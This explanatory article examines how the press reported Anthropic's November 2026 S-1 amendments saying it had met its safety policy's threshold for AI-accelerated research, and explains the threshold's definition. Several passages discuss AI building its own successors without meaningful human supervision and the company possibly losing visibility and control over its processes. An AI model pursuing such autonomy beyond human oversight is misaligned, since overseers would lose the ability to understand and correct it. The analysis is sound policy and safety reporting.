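# How the press reported Anthropic's November 2026 disclosure on recursive self-improvement

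## What was disclosed, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, told prospective shareholders that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns how much AI is speeding up AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. On 2 November it had written that it might soon meet the threshold. Both statements appeared in amendments to the document Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing.

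Journalists connected the disclosure with recursive self-improvement, roughly the idea of AI systems that design and build their own successors. Three of their phrases need checking against the disclosure's text. The technology site Gizmodo ran Mike Pearl's *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered* (2026). The news site NewsBytes reported that Anthropic "may have achieved" recursive self-improvement. Developpez.com, a French site for software developers, published *Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche*, in which "dangereusement proche" means "dangerously close".

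Framing is the use of wording and emphasis to tell readers how to interpret a fact. A headline can frame a fact differently from its article, so each needs to be checked separately.

### The filing and the safety policy

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Most of it is a prospectus, which is meant to inform investors about the business, its accounts, who controls it and what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. On the cover, the company warned that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that nobody may sell the shares until the registration takes effect.

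The SEC does not vouch for any of this. The same cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A sentence about AI progress in an S-1 is therefore the company's own statement, though it has more legal weight than a blog post because investors can sue over material errors and omissions.

Companies routinely amend an S-1. Under US law, the registration would take effect automatically twenty days after filing, which is rarely long enough, so companies include a clause that keeps postponing the date, as Anthropic did on its cover. In the meantime, SEC staff send comments, a new quarter's accounts become available, and the company and its banks settle the price. Anthropic left the price range and the number of shares blank in October, and both were still blank in its *Amendment No. 1 to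 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Some of the edits were tiny. One changed when the company planned to create a special class of employee stock, from "upon the completion of this offering" in October to "immediately prior to" completion a week later.

Other edits were more substantial. Writing for the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that Anthropic had updated the accounts with third-quarter figures and added disclosures about AI accelerating its own research and the associated safety risks. Readers therefore need to know which sentences changed to judge whether an amendment is news.

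A risk factor is a passage in an S-1 that tells investors what could go wrong. Companies write these passages mostly in the conditional, and they include remote dangers alongside likely ones because leaving a risk out can expose them to a lawsuit. This makes it hard to tell a serious warning from one included as a legal precaution, especially in a long filing. Anthropic's first filing had 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (an IPO is an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). Two days after that filing appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a close reading of it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He skipped much of the text as "technical and uninteresting, often pro forma". But one of his main conclusions was that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which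 he equated with recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On his reading, recursive self-improvement was in the filing before either amendment.

Anthropic says it has met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that commits it to stronger security, monitoring and testing as its models become able to do more dangerous or consequential things. Anthropic writes the policy, decides whether a threshold applies and can revise the text. In early November it was considering a revision to preserve human control over AI development, 杨 reported. The threshold it says it has met covers AI research and development, and applies if the company either observes or expects a specified speed-up in AI progress. According to Pearl, the policy then requires Anthropic to explore ways to reach "unprecedented levels of security" and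 to build a near-total awareness of what its models are doing, under the label "eyes on everything". Anthropic must also get so good at attacking its own systems that bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, become redundant. Pearl did not list a halt to training among the requirements.

### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Anthropic had defined recursive self-improvement five months earlier in *When AI builds itself*, an essay from its Anthropic Institute that appeared on 4 June 2026. Fortune (2026) identified the authors as Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They reserved the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". "We are not there yet," they wrote, adding that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Their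 timeline of AI development runs from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to the present, when agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), reported that leading AI companies disagree on what the phrase means. They wrote that some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require full autonomy. People use the phrase for three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

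The loosest use covers AI helping with AI research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The amount of help has grown. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, the company said, Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps to build AI in this sense, so a headline that meant only this would report little that was new.

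"Recursive self-improvement" can also mean AI speeding up AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column of 7 May, quoted Anthropic on early signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", then explained in its own words that this process is known as recursive self-improvement. Four weeks later, Anthropic's essay used the term for something much more demanding.

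The essay gives plenty of evidence of acceleration, though the quality of that evidence varies. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Cleaner evidence comes from a test the company gives each new model, which has to make code that trains a small AI system run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human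 researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

All of these figures measure the speed of particular kinds of work. They don't directly show how much faster AI as a whole is improving, because that also depends on computing power, energy and people having time to check the results. The threshold in the safety policy is about this overall pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article in the newsletter Future Shock, described it as AI-assisted research doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold therefore concerns acceleration, whatever the press called it.

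Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in the strictest sense, to mean AI building its successor without people. The essay is more cautious about this. It said Claude could already match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its ability to choose what to work on. Favaro and Clark said this missing judgement separated current AI from a system that could design its own successor. In their most striking experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms the weak supervisor, and the score was the percentage of that gap recovered when the weak model supervised the strong one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered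 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

A second test measured judgement more directly. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the suggestions with what the human had done. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better 64% of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human did badly, the result is weak evidence about who has better judgement overall, but it is decent evidence of improvement from model to model.

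People can only forecast when full autonomy will arrive. Clark told Axios in May that AI would probably handle the whole training of a successor model before 2029, and put the odds at more than 60%. In September the Associated Press noted that Anthropic had not explicitly said how close it was.

AI can help with AI development without speeding it up, and can speed it up without recursive self-improvement, but these uses are easy to confuse. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that as AI does more of the work, the work gets faster, because AI operates much more quickly than people do. If so, more help from AI means faster progress, and faster progress comes with more autonomy for AI. But AI might write most of a company's code while progress still waits on human reviewers, a bottleneck anticipated in the essay. And in one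 of the futures that Favaro and Clark sketched, AI development is largely automated and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, while humans still set the research directions and judge the results. That would be an enormous acceleration, but it would not meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

The strict definition is the fair standard for judging the coverage, at least where a journalist attributes a claim to Anthropic. Anthropic had published it months before the filing, and it is close to what most readers will picture when they hear of an AI that builds itself.

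### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 4 June: Anthropic publishes "When AI builds itself".
- 26 October: Anthropic files its S-1 (the first filing).
- 2 November: Anthropic files the first amendment and writes that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 3 November: DoNews reports on the amendment. The Developpez.com article is online by this date.
- 10 November: Anthropic files the second amendment and writes that it has met the threshold.
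- 16 November: Gizmodo publishes Pearl's article.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

Pearl had written that trading was expected to start that Thursday, and it did. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) carried the Associated Press report of the opening. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. Investors had nine days between the second amendment and the first trade.

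The order of events also affects what each journalist could have known. The Developpez.com headline writer had, at most, the first filing and the first amendment, and so could have known only that Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold. Pearl had both amendments and quoted from each.

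## What do the three versions of the filing say?

In fifteen days, Anthropic went from describing its own acceleration as a possible risk to deciding that it had met a safety threshold. The changes amount to only a few sentences in the risk factors.

The table sorts the main statements by subject, tense, and whether Anthropic was reporting something it had observed, stating something it expected, or only naming a possible risk.

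| Version | What Anthropic wrote | Subject | Tense | Observed or expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filing, 26 October | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards | Anthropic | Conditional | Neither: a possible risk |
| First filing, 26 October | Flaws "could propagate into the next versions" of its models | Flaws in current models | Conditional | Neither: a possible risk |
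| First amendment, 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards | Anthropic | Past | Observed, but late |
| First amendment, 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the policy's definition | Anthropic | Conditional, near future | Expected |
| First amendment, 2 November | It had "not designated any of our current models" as exceeding the threshold | Anthropic | Past up to the present | Neither: no finding yet |
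| First amendment, 2 November | It does not expect to be able to let Claude build its most advanced models safely without meaningful human supervision | Anthropic | Present, about the future | Expected |
| Second amendment, 10 November | Its use of AI "has already been accelerating" its research | Anthropic's use of AI | Past up to the present | Observed |
| Second amendment, 10 November | It "may experience a further increase" in the rate of progress | Anthropic | Conditional | Expected |
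| Second amendment, 10 November | "We made a determination that we have met this threshold" | Anthropic | Past, with a present result | Expected, at least in part |

### The acceleration that Anthropic missed

The October filing contained two warnings about using AI to build AI, both on page 28, according to *Anthropic's IPO statement* by the political commentator Carpenter (2026). Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude, and one warning was that a "systemic flaw, bias, or error" in a current model could pass into the next one and compound over several generations, in ways that may be hard to detect or repair. Anthropic added that it might be less able to release its most capable models if it failed to manage such risks.

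Anthropic's other warning was that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards. Its models' capabilities might then advance faster than its work on security and on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. In that case the company might be unable to assess or reduce the resulting risks, and safety incidents would become more likely.

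A company could miss a speed-up in its own work because the usual measures of AI progress are tests of finished models, and the research behind a model is over by the time anyone can test it. Zinner reported that Anthropic, in the second amendment, described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". Suppose that a company's researchers began working twice as fast in January and their first model was ready for testing in June. Nothing unusual would show up in the test scores for five months, and the company might need several more models to tell a trend from one good result.

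These two October warnings are entirely conditional. On page 186, outside the risk factors, Anthropic wrote more firmly that AI's rapid advancement "will impact the economy and society". But that statement was about AI in general, and even there Anthropic wrote only that disruption "could" follow.

A week later Anthropic changed the warning about speed to an admission that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and it kept those words in the second amendment. This change needs the least interpretation of any between the versions, because it concerns something that had already happened inside the company and doesn't depend on a forecast.

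In the paragraph containing the admission, Anthropic didn't say when the episode happened, how large the speed-up was, or how long the delay lasted. It may have meant a 2025 speed-up that it discussed in its August risk report, a published assessment of the dangers from its models, but it did not make that connection itself. Zinner reported that the company was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI. If that was the episode Anthropic had in mind, AI was not the main cause of the acceleration it missed.

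The admission is also easy to misread. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, translated the whole paragraph but summarised this part as saying that Anthropic had used AI to build new models, and that some of them had leapt ahead without the team noticing. That would be a different and more alarming event. A company can fail to notice that better models are arriving more quickly even if it knows exactly what each of its models can do.

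Carpenter was still quoting the October wording on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had already failed to notice what the October wording said it "may" fail to notice.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Most of the new material in the first amendment was financial. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amendment showed third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The amendment also listed a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

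The risk factors, however, included a new sentence about the safety policy. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

"Imminently" makes this sound urgent, while "may" leaves open whether it will happen at all. Anthropic gave no date. Nor did it explain what had led it to this view, a gap that Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, called "the unresolved issue". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and an S-1/A is an amended S-1.)

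The order of the sentences also matters, and ITHome's translation preserves it. Anthropic first warned that its growing use of AI could improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop, test and put in place the matching safety measures. It then admitted that it had missed an acceleration before and might do so again. Only after that did it introduce the threshold, as an example.

The example is strange because a company that sees an acceleration coming has not failed to notice it. Anthropic probably meant it to illustrate the wider problem of research outpacing safety work. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had failed to notice the threshold, or had already crossed it without realising.

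The translated sentence also includes an aside saying that Anthropic was relying on its next models, not its existing ones. Any journalist who read the full paragraph on 2 November could therefore have seen this contrast, which became central to the second amendment.

Anthropic then added: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Anthropic could say this without having found that its models fall below the threshold, and it said it was still assessing the data. ITHome translated the sentence as a determination that no existing model had exceeded the threshold. The summary above Hunt's article also describes the company as "saying current models have not crossed it yet", although Hunt gave the more careful version further down.

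Anthropic changed its position eight days later. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first version to include a price range, $70 to $78 a share, and the number of shares on offer, 825 million. Investors learned of the determination and the price range from the same document.

Pearl quoted the new passage at length. In it, Anthropic first observed that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development", then forecast that it "may experience a further increase in the rate of progress in AI capabilities". It cited the policy's "observe or expect" rule and concluded that "we made a determination that we have met this threshold".

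"Have met" sounds like a report of something that has already happened. It is one in the narrow sense that Anthropic had satisfied the conditions of a rule, but the rule allows a forecast to satisfy them. The statement is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that what was forecast has happened, just as a storm warning can be in force before the wind rises.

The grounds for the determination are less clear. Anthropic wrote that it was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This could mean that Anthropic relied only on expectations, including about its rate of progress, or that it combined a forecast about future models with a rate of progress it had at least partly measured. The end of the sentence excludes only "what we have observed from current models", so either reading is possible. Reporters can safely say that Anthropic did not base its decision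 on observations of current models, but the wording does not support calling the decision pure guesswork.

At least one outsider had already reached a similar conclusion from observation. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed METR's new report on acceleration at Anthropic. Speaking for herself and not for METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but gave a different reason.

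### What Anthropic cut and what it kept

"May imminently meet" disappeared from the second amendment because events had overtaken it. Two other deletions are more interesting.

Anthropic replaced the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" with "the AI research and development capability threshold" and "a specified degree of accelerated progress". Pearl pointed out that readers now have to work out for themselves that the threshold is the same. He worked this out by tracing the words "observe or expect" to the part of the policy that deals with "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is good evidence that he was right.

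As Anthropic's claim became stronger, from "may" to "have", its description of the acceleration became milder and much drier. Someone who read only the second amendment would have to look up the policy to learn how large the acceleration has to be. The passage still linked the acceleration to AI by stating that the company's use of AI was already speeding up its research.

Anthropic also dropped the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. The evidence suggests that this was not because a current model had met the threshold. In the same version, the company wrote that its decision did not rest on current models. A day earlier, it had released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on the model's capabilities and safety that accompanies its release. As Zinner reported, Anthropic said there that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this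 assessment is uncertain".

Zinner saw no contradiction between the two documents, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Still, the deleted sentence and the new one together would have told readers that Anthropic had met the threshold but had designated none of its models as exceeding it. Readers might reasonably have asked what had met it.

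Anthropic kept the admission about the past and the line "We continue to assess the underlying data". It also wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Anthropic made the determination while the analysis was still going on, and presented it that way.

Journalists had little else from the company to work with. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had said only that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration".

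### Human supervision

In the first amendment, Anthropic also discussed letting Claude build its own successors. This passage is closer to recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense Anthropic defined in June, than anything the company wrote about the threshold. According to Hunt, the company "does not anticipate being able to safely use Claude" to design and build successive generations of frontier (most advanced) models fully autonomously and without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Hunt added the condition "if and when that becomes technically possible".

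People don't write "if and when" about something that is already possible, so the condition implies that on 2 November Anthropic did not think Claude could build its successors on its own.

In the rest of the statement, Anthropic predicted what it would be unable to do safely, but did not promise never to do it. ITHome's translation is firmer. It uses the verb 打算, "to intend", and the article describes the statement as a commitment to keep people involved in research for the foreseeable future. Hunt paraphrased the sentence rather than quoting it, so its exact verb is less certain than the wording of the other passages. But if Hunt's paraphrase is close to the original, ITHome reported a prediction as a commitment.

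The difference matters because a company can judge something unsafe and still come under pressure to do it. Mowshowitz had already concluded from the first filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can automate most of its research while people continue to supervise it. With a pledge, investors would have known which position Anthropic would give up if the two conflicted.

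Anthropic was considering revising its policy to preserve human control, but that is not a pledge either. Hunt noted that the company had not said when any update would come.

In the second amendment, Anthropic warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. Anthropic therefore told investors that it could lose the human understanding it made a condition of safe development.

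### What Anthropic did not claim

In none of these passages did Anthropic write that recursive self-improvement had occurred, or predict when it would.

In a separate part of the first amendment, which Pearl quoted, Anthropic did use the term, saying that its policy sets out plans for handling the risks "as we approach what has been termed 'recursive self-improvement'". The phrase "as we approach" implies that Anthropic has not got there yet, but suggests that it thinks it is heading there. The words "has been termed" are oddly distant, given that Anthropic had published its own definition five months earlier. Mowshowitz noticed a similar reserve in the first filing, which mentions existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) only briefly and "in the passive voice".

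Readers can check the coverage by looking at who acts in each statement. According to the statements in the table, Anthropic missed an acceleration, expected more of it and met a threshold, and Anthropic's use of AI had sped up research. None of the statements describes Claude improving itself. The closest is the one on supervision, which describes Claude as a tool that the company might one day use. In these passages Anthropic did not withdraw its June statement that it had yet to reach recursive self-improvement.

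A line in the founders' letter that Anthropic published with its offering documents comes closer to implying that recursive self-improvement has begun. The founders wrote that building AI safely may require the company to "modulate" the very fast pace at which capabilities are compounding, "especially when this is driven by AI systems building themselves". "When" could mean that this is already happening or that it might happen later. The line is therefore weak support for the claim, but it helps explain why someone who read the whole package might believe it.

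Anthropic also gave few details about the acceleration it expects. Zinner noted that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. An investor reading the second amendment could not tell whether Anthropic expected to pass the threshold narrowly within weeks or by a wide margin a year later. METR had access to some of the company's internal evidence, but it said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing material that included "forecasts of metrics for future models", which the public would need to check the company's conclusion. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers.

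## What does the threshold measure, and is meeting it the same as recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic has kept its forecasts private, but its public *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the rule it applied to them. That version took effect on 8 July and was still current in November, when both Cotra and Pearl linked to it. The threshold covers the automation of AI research and development (R&D), and Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways.

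One is replacement. Anthropic would have to determine that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five of what people cost. The other is acceleration, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them.
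- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Anthropic met the threshold through the acceleration part of the definition, which is the only part that contains the words "observe or expect" that Anthropic quoted in the second amendment. Replacement looks further off. As Zinner reported, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to being able to replace the research staff.

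### The parts of the definition

The 2018 to 2024 baseline that readers may find when they look up the threshold is out of date. It comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026. The test then was whether a model could deliver in one year what had taken two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. This could mean either doubling overall AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it meant overall AI progress, and it dropped the fixed period in version 3.1 of the policy. It tightened the wording again in July.

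| Version | Baseline | How Anthropic can meet it | Where the trend must point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | A model "could" double the pace | No condition |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Observe or expect a doubling | Further acceleration is possible |
| 3.4, July 2026 | That expected rate, and the fastest rate sustained without such help | Observe or expect a doubling | Further acceleration is likely |

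The July change covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas were running out and progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as expected without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the speedup from AI. It therefore added a comparison with its own past progress, measured over at least three generations of models so that one unusually good release can't determine the baseline.

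Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly scaleup rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's illustration, training uses three times as much computing power in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company that doubled its rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup.

On the same figures, researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster brings diminishing returns. Cotra used a simple economic model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). If computing power stays on its old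 path, research labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra's own range was four to nine times. She suggested that the figure might be about ten by now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. She acknowledged that these estimates are rough. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March would reach only the bottom of her range.

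"Aggregate capabilities" means the overall ability of AI models, so a huge gain in coding alone would not meet the threshold. Anthropic did not specify a measure in the definition. According to Cotra, METR's published measurement used an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The condition about causes is easier to meet. Anthropic only has to find it plausible, not prove, that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Still, a doubling that came mainly from hiring people or buying chips would not qualify. The 2025 speed-up would have failed this condition however large it was, because Anthropic was fairly confident it came from factors other than AI.

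The condition about the future trend excludes a one-off jump, because Anthropic wants to detect a speed-up that leads to further speed-ups. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would settle at a higher but constant speed.

The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, with good reason, because measurements lag behind research and stronger security takes time to build. But the policy does not define "expect". It sets no minimum probability or time limit for the forecast, so the word could cover a better-than-even chance next month or near-certainty about the year after next. The phrase has been in the policy since at least April, so Anthropic did not devise it for the November amendments.

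### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical company's AI capabilities would normally grow by an effective ninefold a year without help from AI, and the company has never sustained a faster pace. AI now does much of its engineering. Over the past year the company measured progress at 1.5 times the normal rate, and it forecasts 2.2 times for its next models. Staff and computing power are growing as usual, so automation is the likely cause. The company expects the trend to lead to further acceleration.

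| | Rate of progress | Equivalent yearly scale-up | At least double (81-fold)? | Who directs the research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured over the past year | 1.5 times normal | 27-fold | No | People |
| Forecast for the next models | 2.2 times normal | About 126-fold | Yes | People |

Either observed or expected progress can meet the threshold. The company qualifies only by expectation, so it can truthfully announce that it has met the threshold while its measured progress is well short of double. The calculation doesn't depend on whether people choose the research questions, judge the results and decide when a model is ready, though they do all three both now and in the forecast.

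If progress in the following year turned out to be only 1.8 times normal, the forecast would have been wrong, but the announcement would still have been correct under the rule, provided the company had expected faster progress.

The choice of baseline can also decide whether the company meets the threshold. Suppose it had once sustained 1.2 times its normal rate without AI. Its forecast of 2.2 times the normal rate would then be 1.83 times its previous best, so the forecast would pass the April version of the test but fail the July one.

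*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the actual speed-up at Anthropic at roughly twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. The threshold falls within that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it.

### Speed without autonomy, and autonomy without speed

The acceleration test measures a rate. Anthropic's June definition of recursive self-improvement instead describes a degree of autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without people doing any of the work. A company could meet the test without achieving recursive self-improvement, and the reverse is also possible.

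In its June essay, Anthropic described three possible futures and wrote that the evidence pointed towards acceleration without full autonomy, in which people still direct largely automated research. Favaro and Clark argued that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, their evidence implied compounding acceleration, because each person would spend nearly all their time on direction and so steer far more work than before.

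AI development could also become autonomous without accelerating much if bottlenecks remained. The essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company takes six months to produce each new model, and that training runs nobody can shorten take up four of those months. An AI system that did all the remaining work instantly would cut the total to four months. If each model were as big an improvement as before, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, even though the AI had built its successor by itself.

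That company would fail the acceleration test, but it would probably meet the threshold by replacement, since its AI could do the whole research staff's job. If the AI cost ten times as much as the staff, the company would fail both tests. Recursive self-improvement could therefore, in principle, happen without meeting Anthropic's threshold.

Replacement is much closer to recursive self-improvement than acceleration is. If Anthropic had announced that its models could replace all its researchers and engineers, a headline about AI that can build its own successor would have been nearly right, though Anthropic might still have chosen to keep people in charge.

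Anthropic's language since the determination fits this distinction. On 4 December, more than three weeks after the company had met the threshold, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was describing something Anthropic could still prevent.

### Why the two are still linked

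The threshold is connected to recursive self-improvement. In the filing, Anthropic presented the policy as covering the approach to recursive self-improvement. In the policy's change log for July, Anthropic said more directly that the threshold "is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that the idea is hard to turn into something measurable.

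In the July note, "onset" implies that recursive self-improvement is a process that can begin before it is complete. That fits poorly with the definition Anthropic published in June, under which an AI system either can build its successor fully autonomously or cannot. Anthropic has used "recursive self-improvement" in both ways, and a journalist who connects the threshold with it is following the company's own account of what the threshold is for.

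The connection also makes sense because better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. If AI causes the speed-up, this feedback loop is already running in a weak form, even if people take part at every step. Anthropic built the loop into its definition by requiring a trend that seems likely to lead to more acceleration.

Speed and autonomy are separate ideas, but a company that wants to speed up research enough may have to give AI a good deal of autonomy. If Cotra is right that doubling progress takes something like a tenfold speed-up in research labour, researchers would have to get through ten days of work in one. They could hardly check every step at that pace, so they would have to delegate more decisions to AI.

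How far the self-improvement loop goes depends on whether each round makes the next one easier or harder. Cotra argued that AI could speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, drawing on METR's findings, wrote that there were no clear bottlenecks and that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year off on a similar extrapolation, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In Cotra's model, ideas also get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. If that help grows too slowly, the acceleration fades.

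Both writers treat full recursive self-improvement as still to come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly calls the threshold an "early warning threshold". METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it, but still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

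The threshold is therefore good evidence about whether Anthropic expects AI-driven progress to be self-reinforcing, but much weaker evidence about whether or when AI will build its successors without people.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Under its original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower, conditional promises. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

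The older promise was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary posted on the day of the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always been able to remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The current policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic's board can approve changes to it. A "binding" commitment here is one that Anthropic has promised to keep until the policy's text changes.

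#### Binding commitments

Two commitments depend directly on the threshold. The first covers external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must see each section, with only legally necessary redactions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company must ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR's review of the August report covered only the section on automated R&D, so it would not have met this requirement on its own.

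The second is a promise to delay AI development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

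Both situations require knowledge about competitors that Anthropic may not have, as it acknowledges in the policy. Neither would apply in a close race where some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

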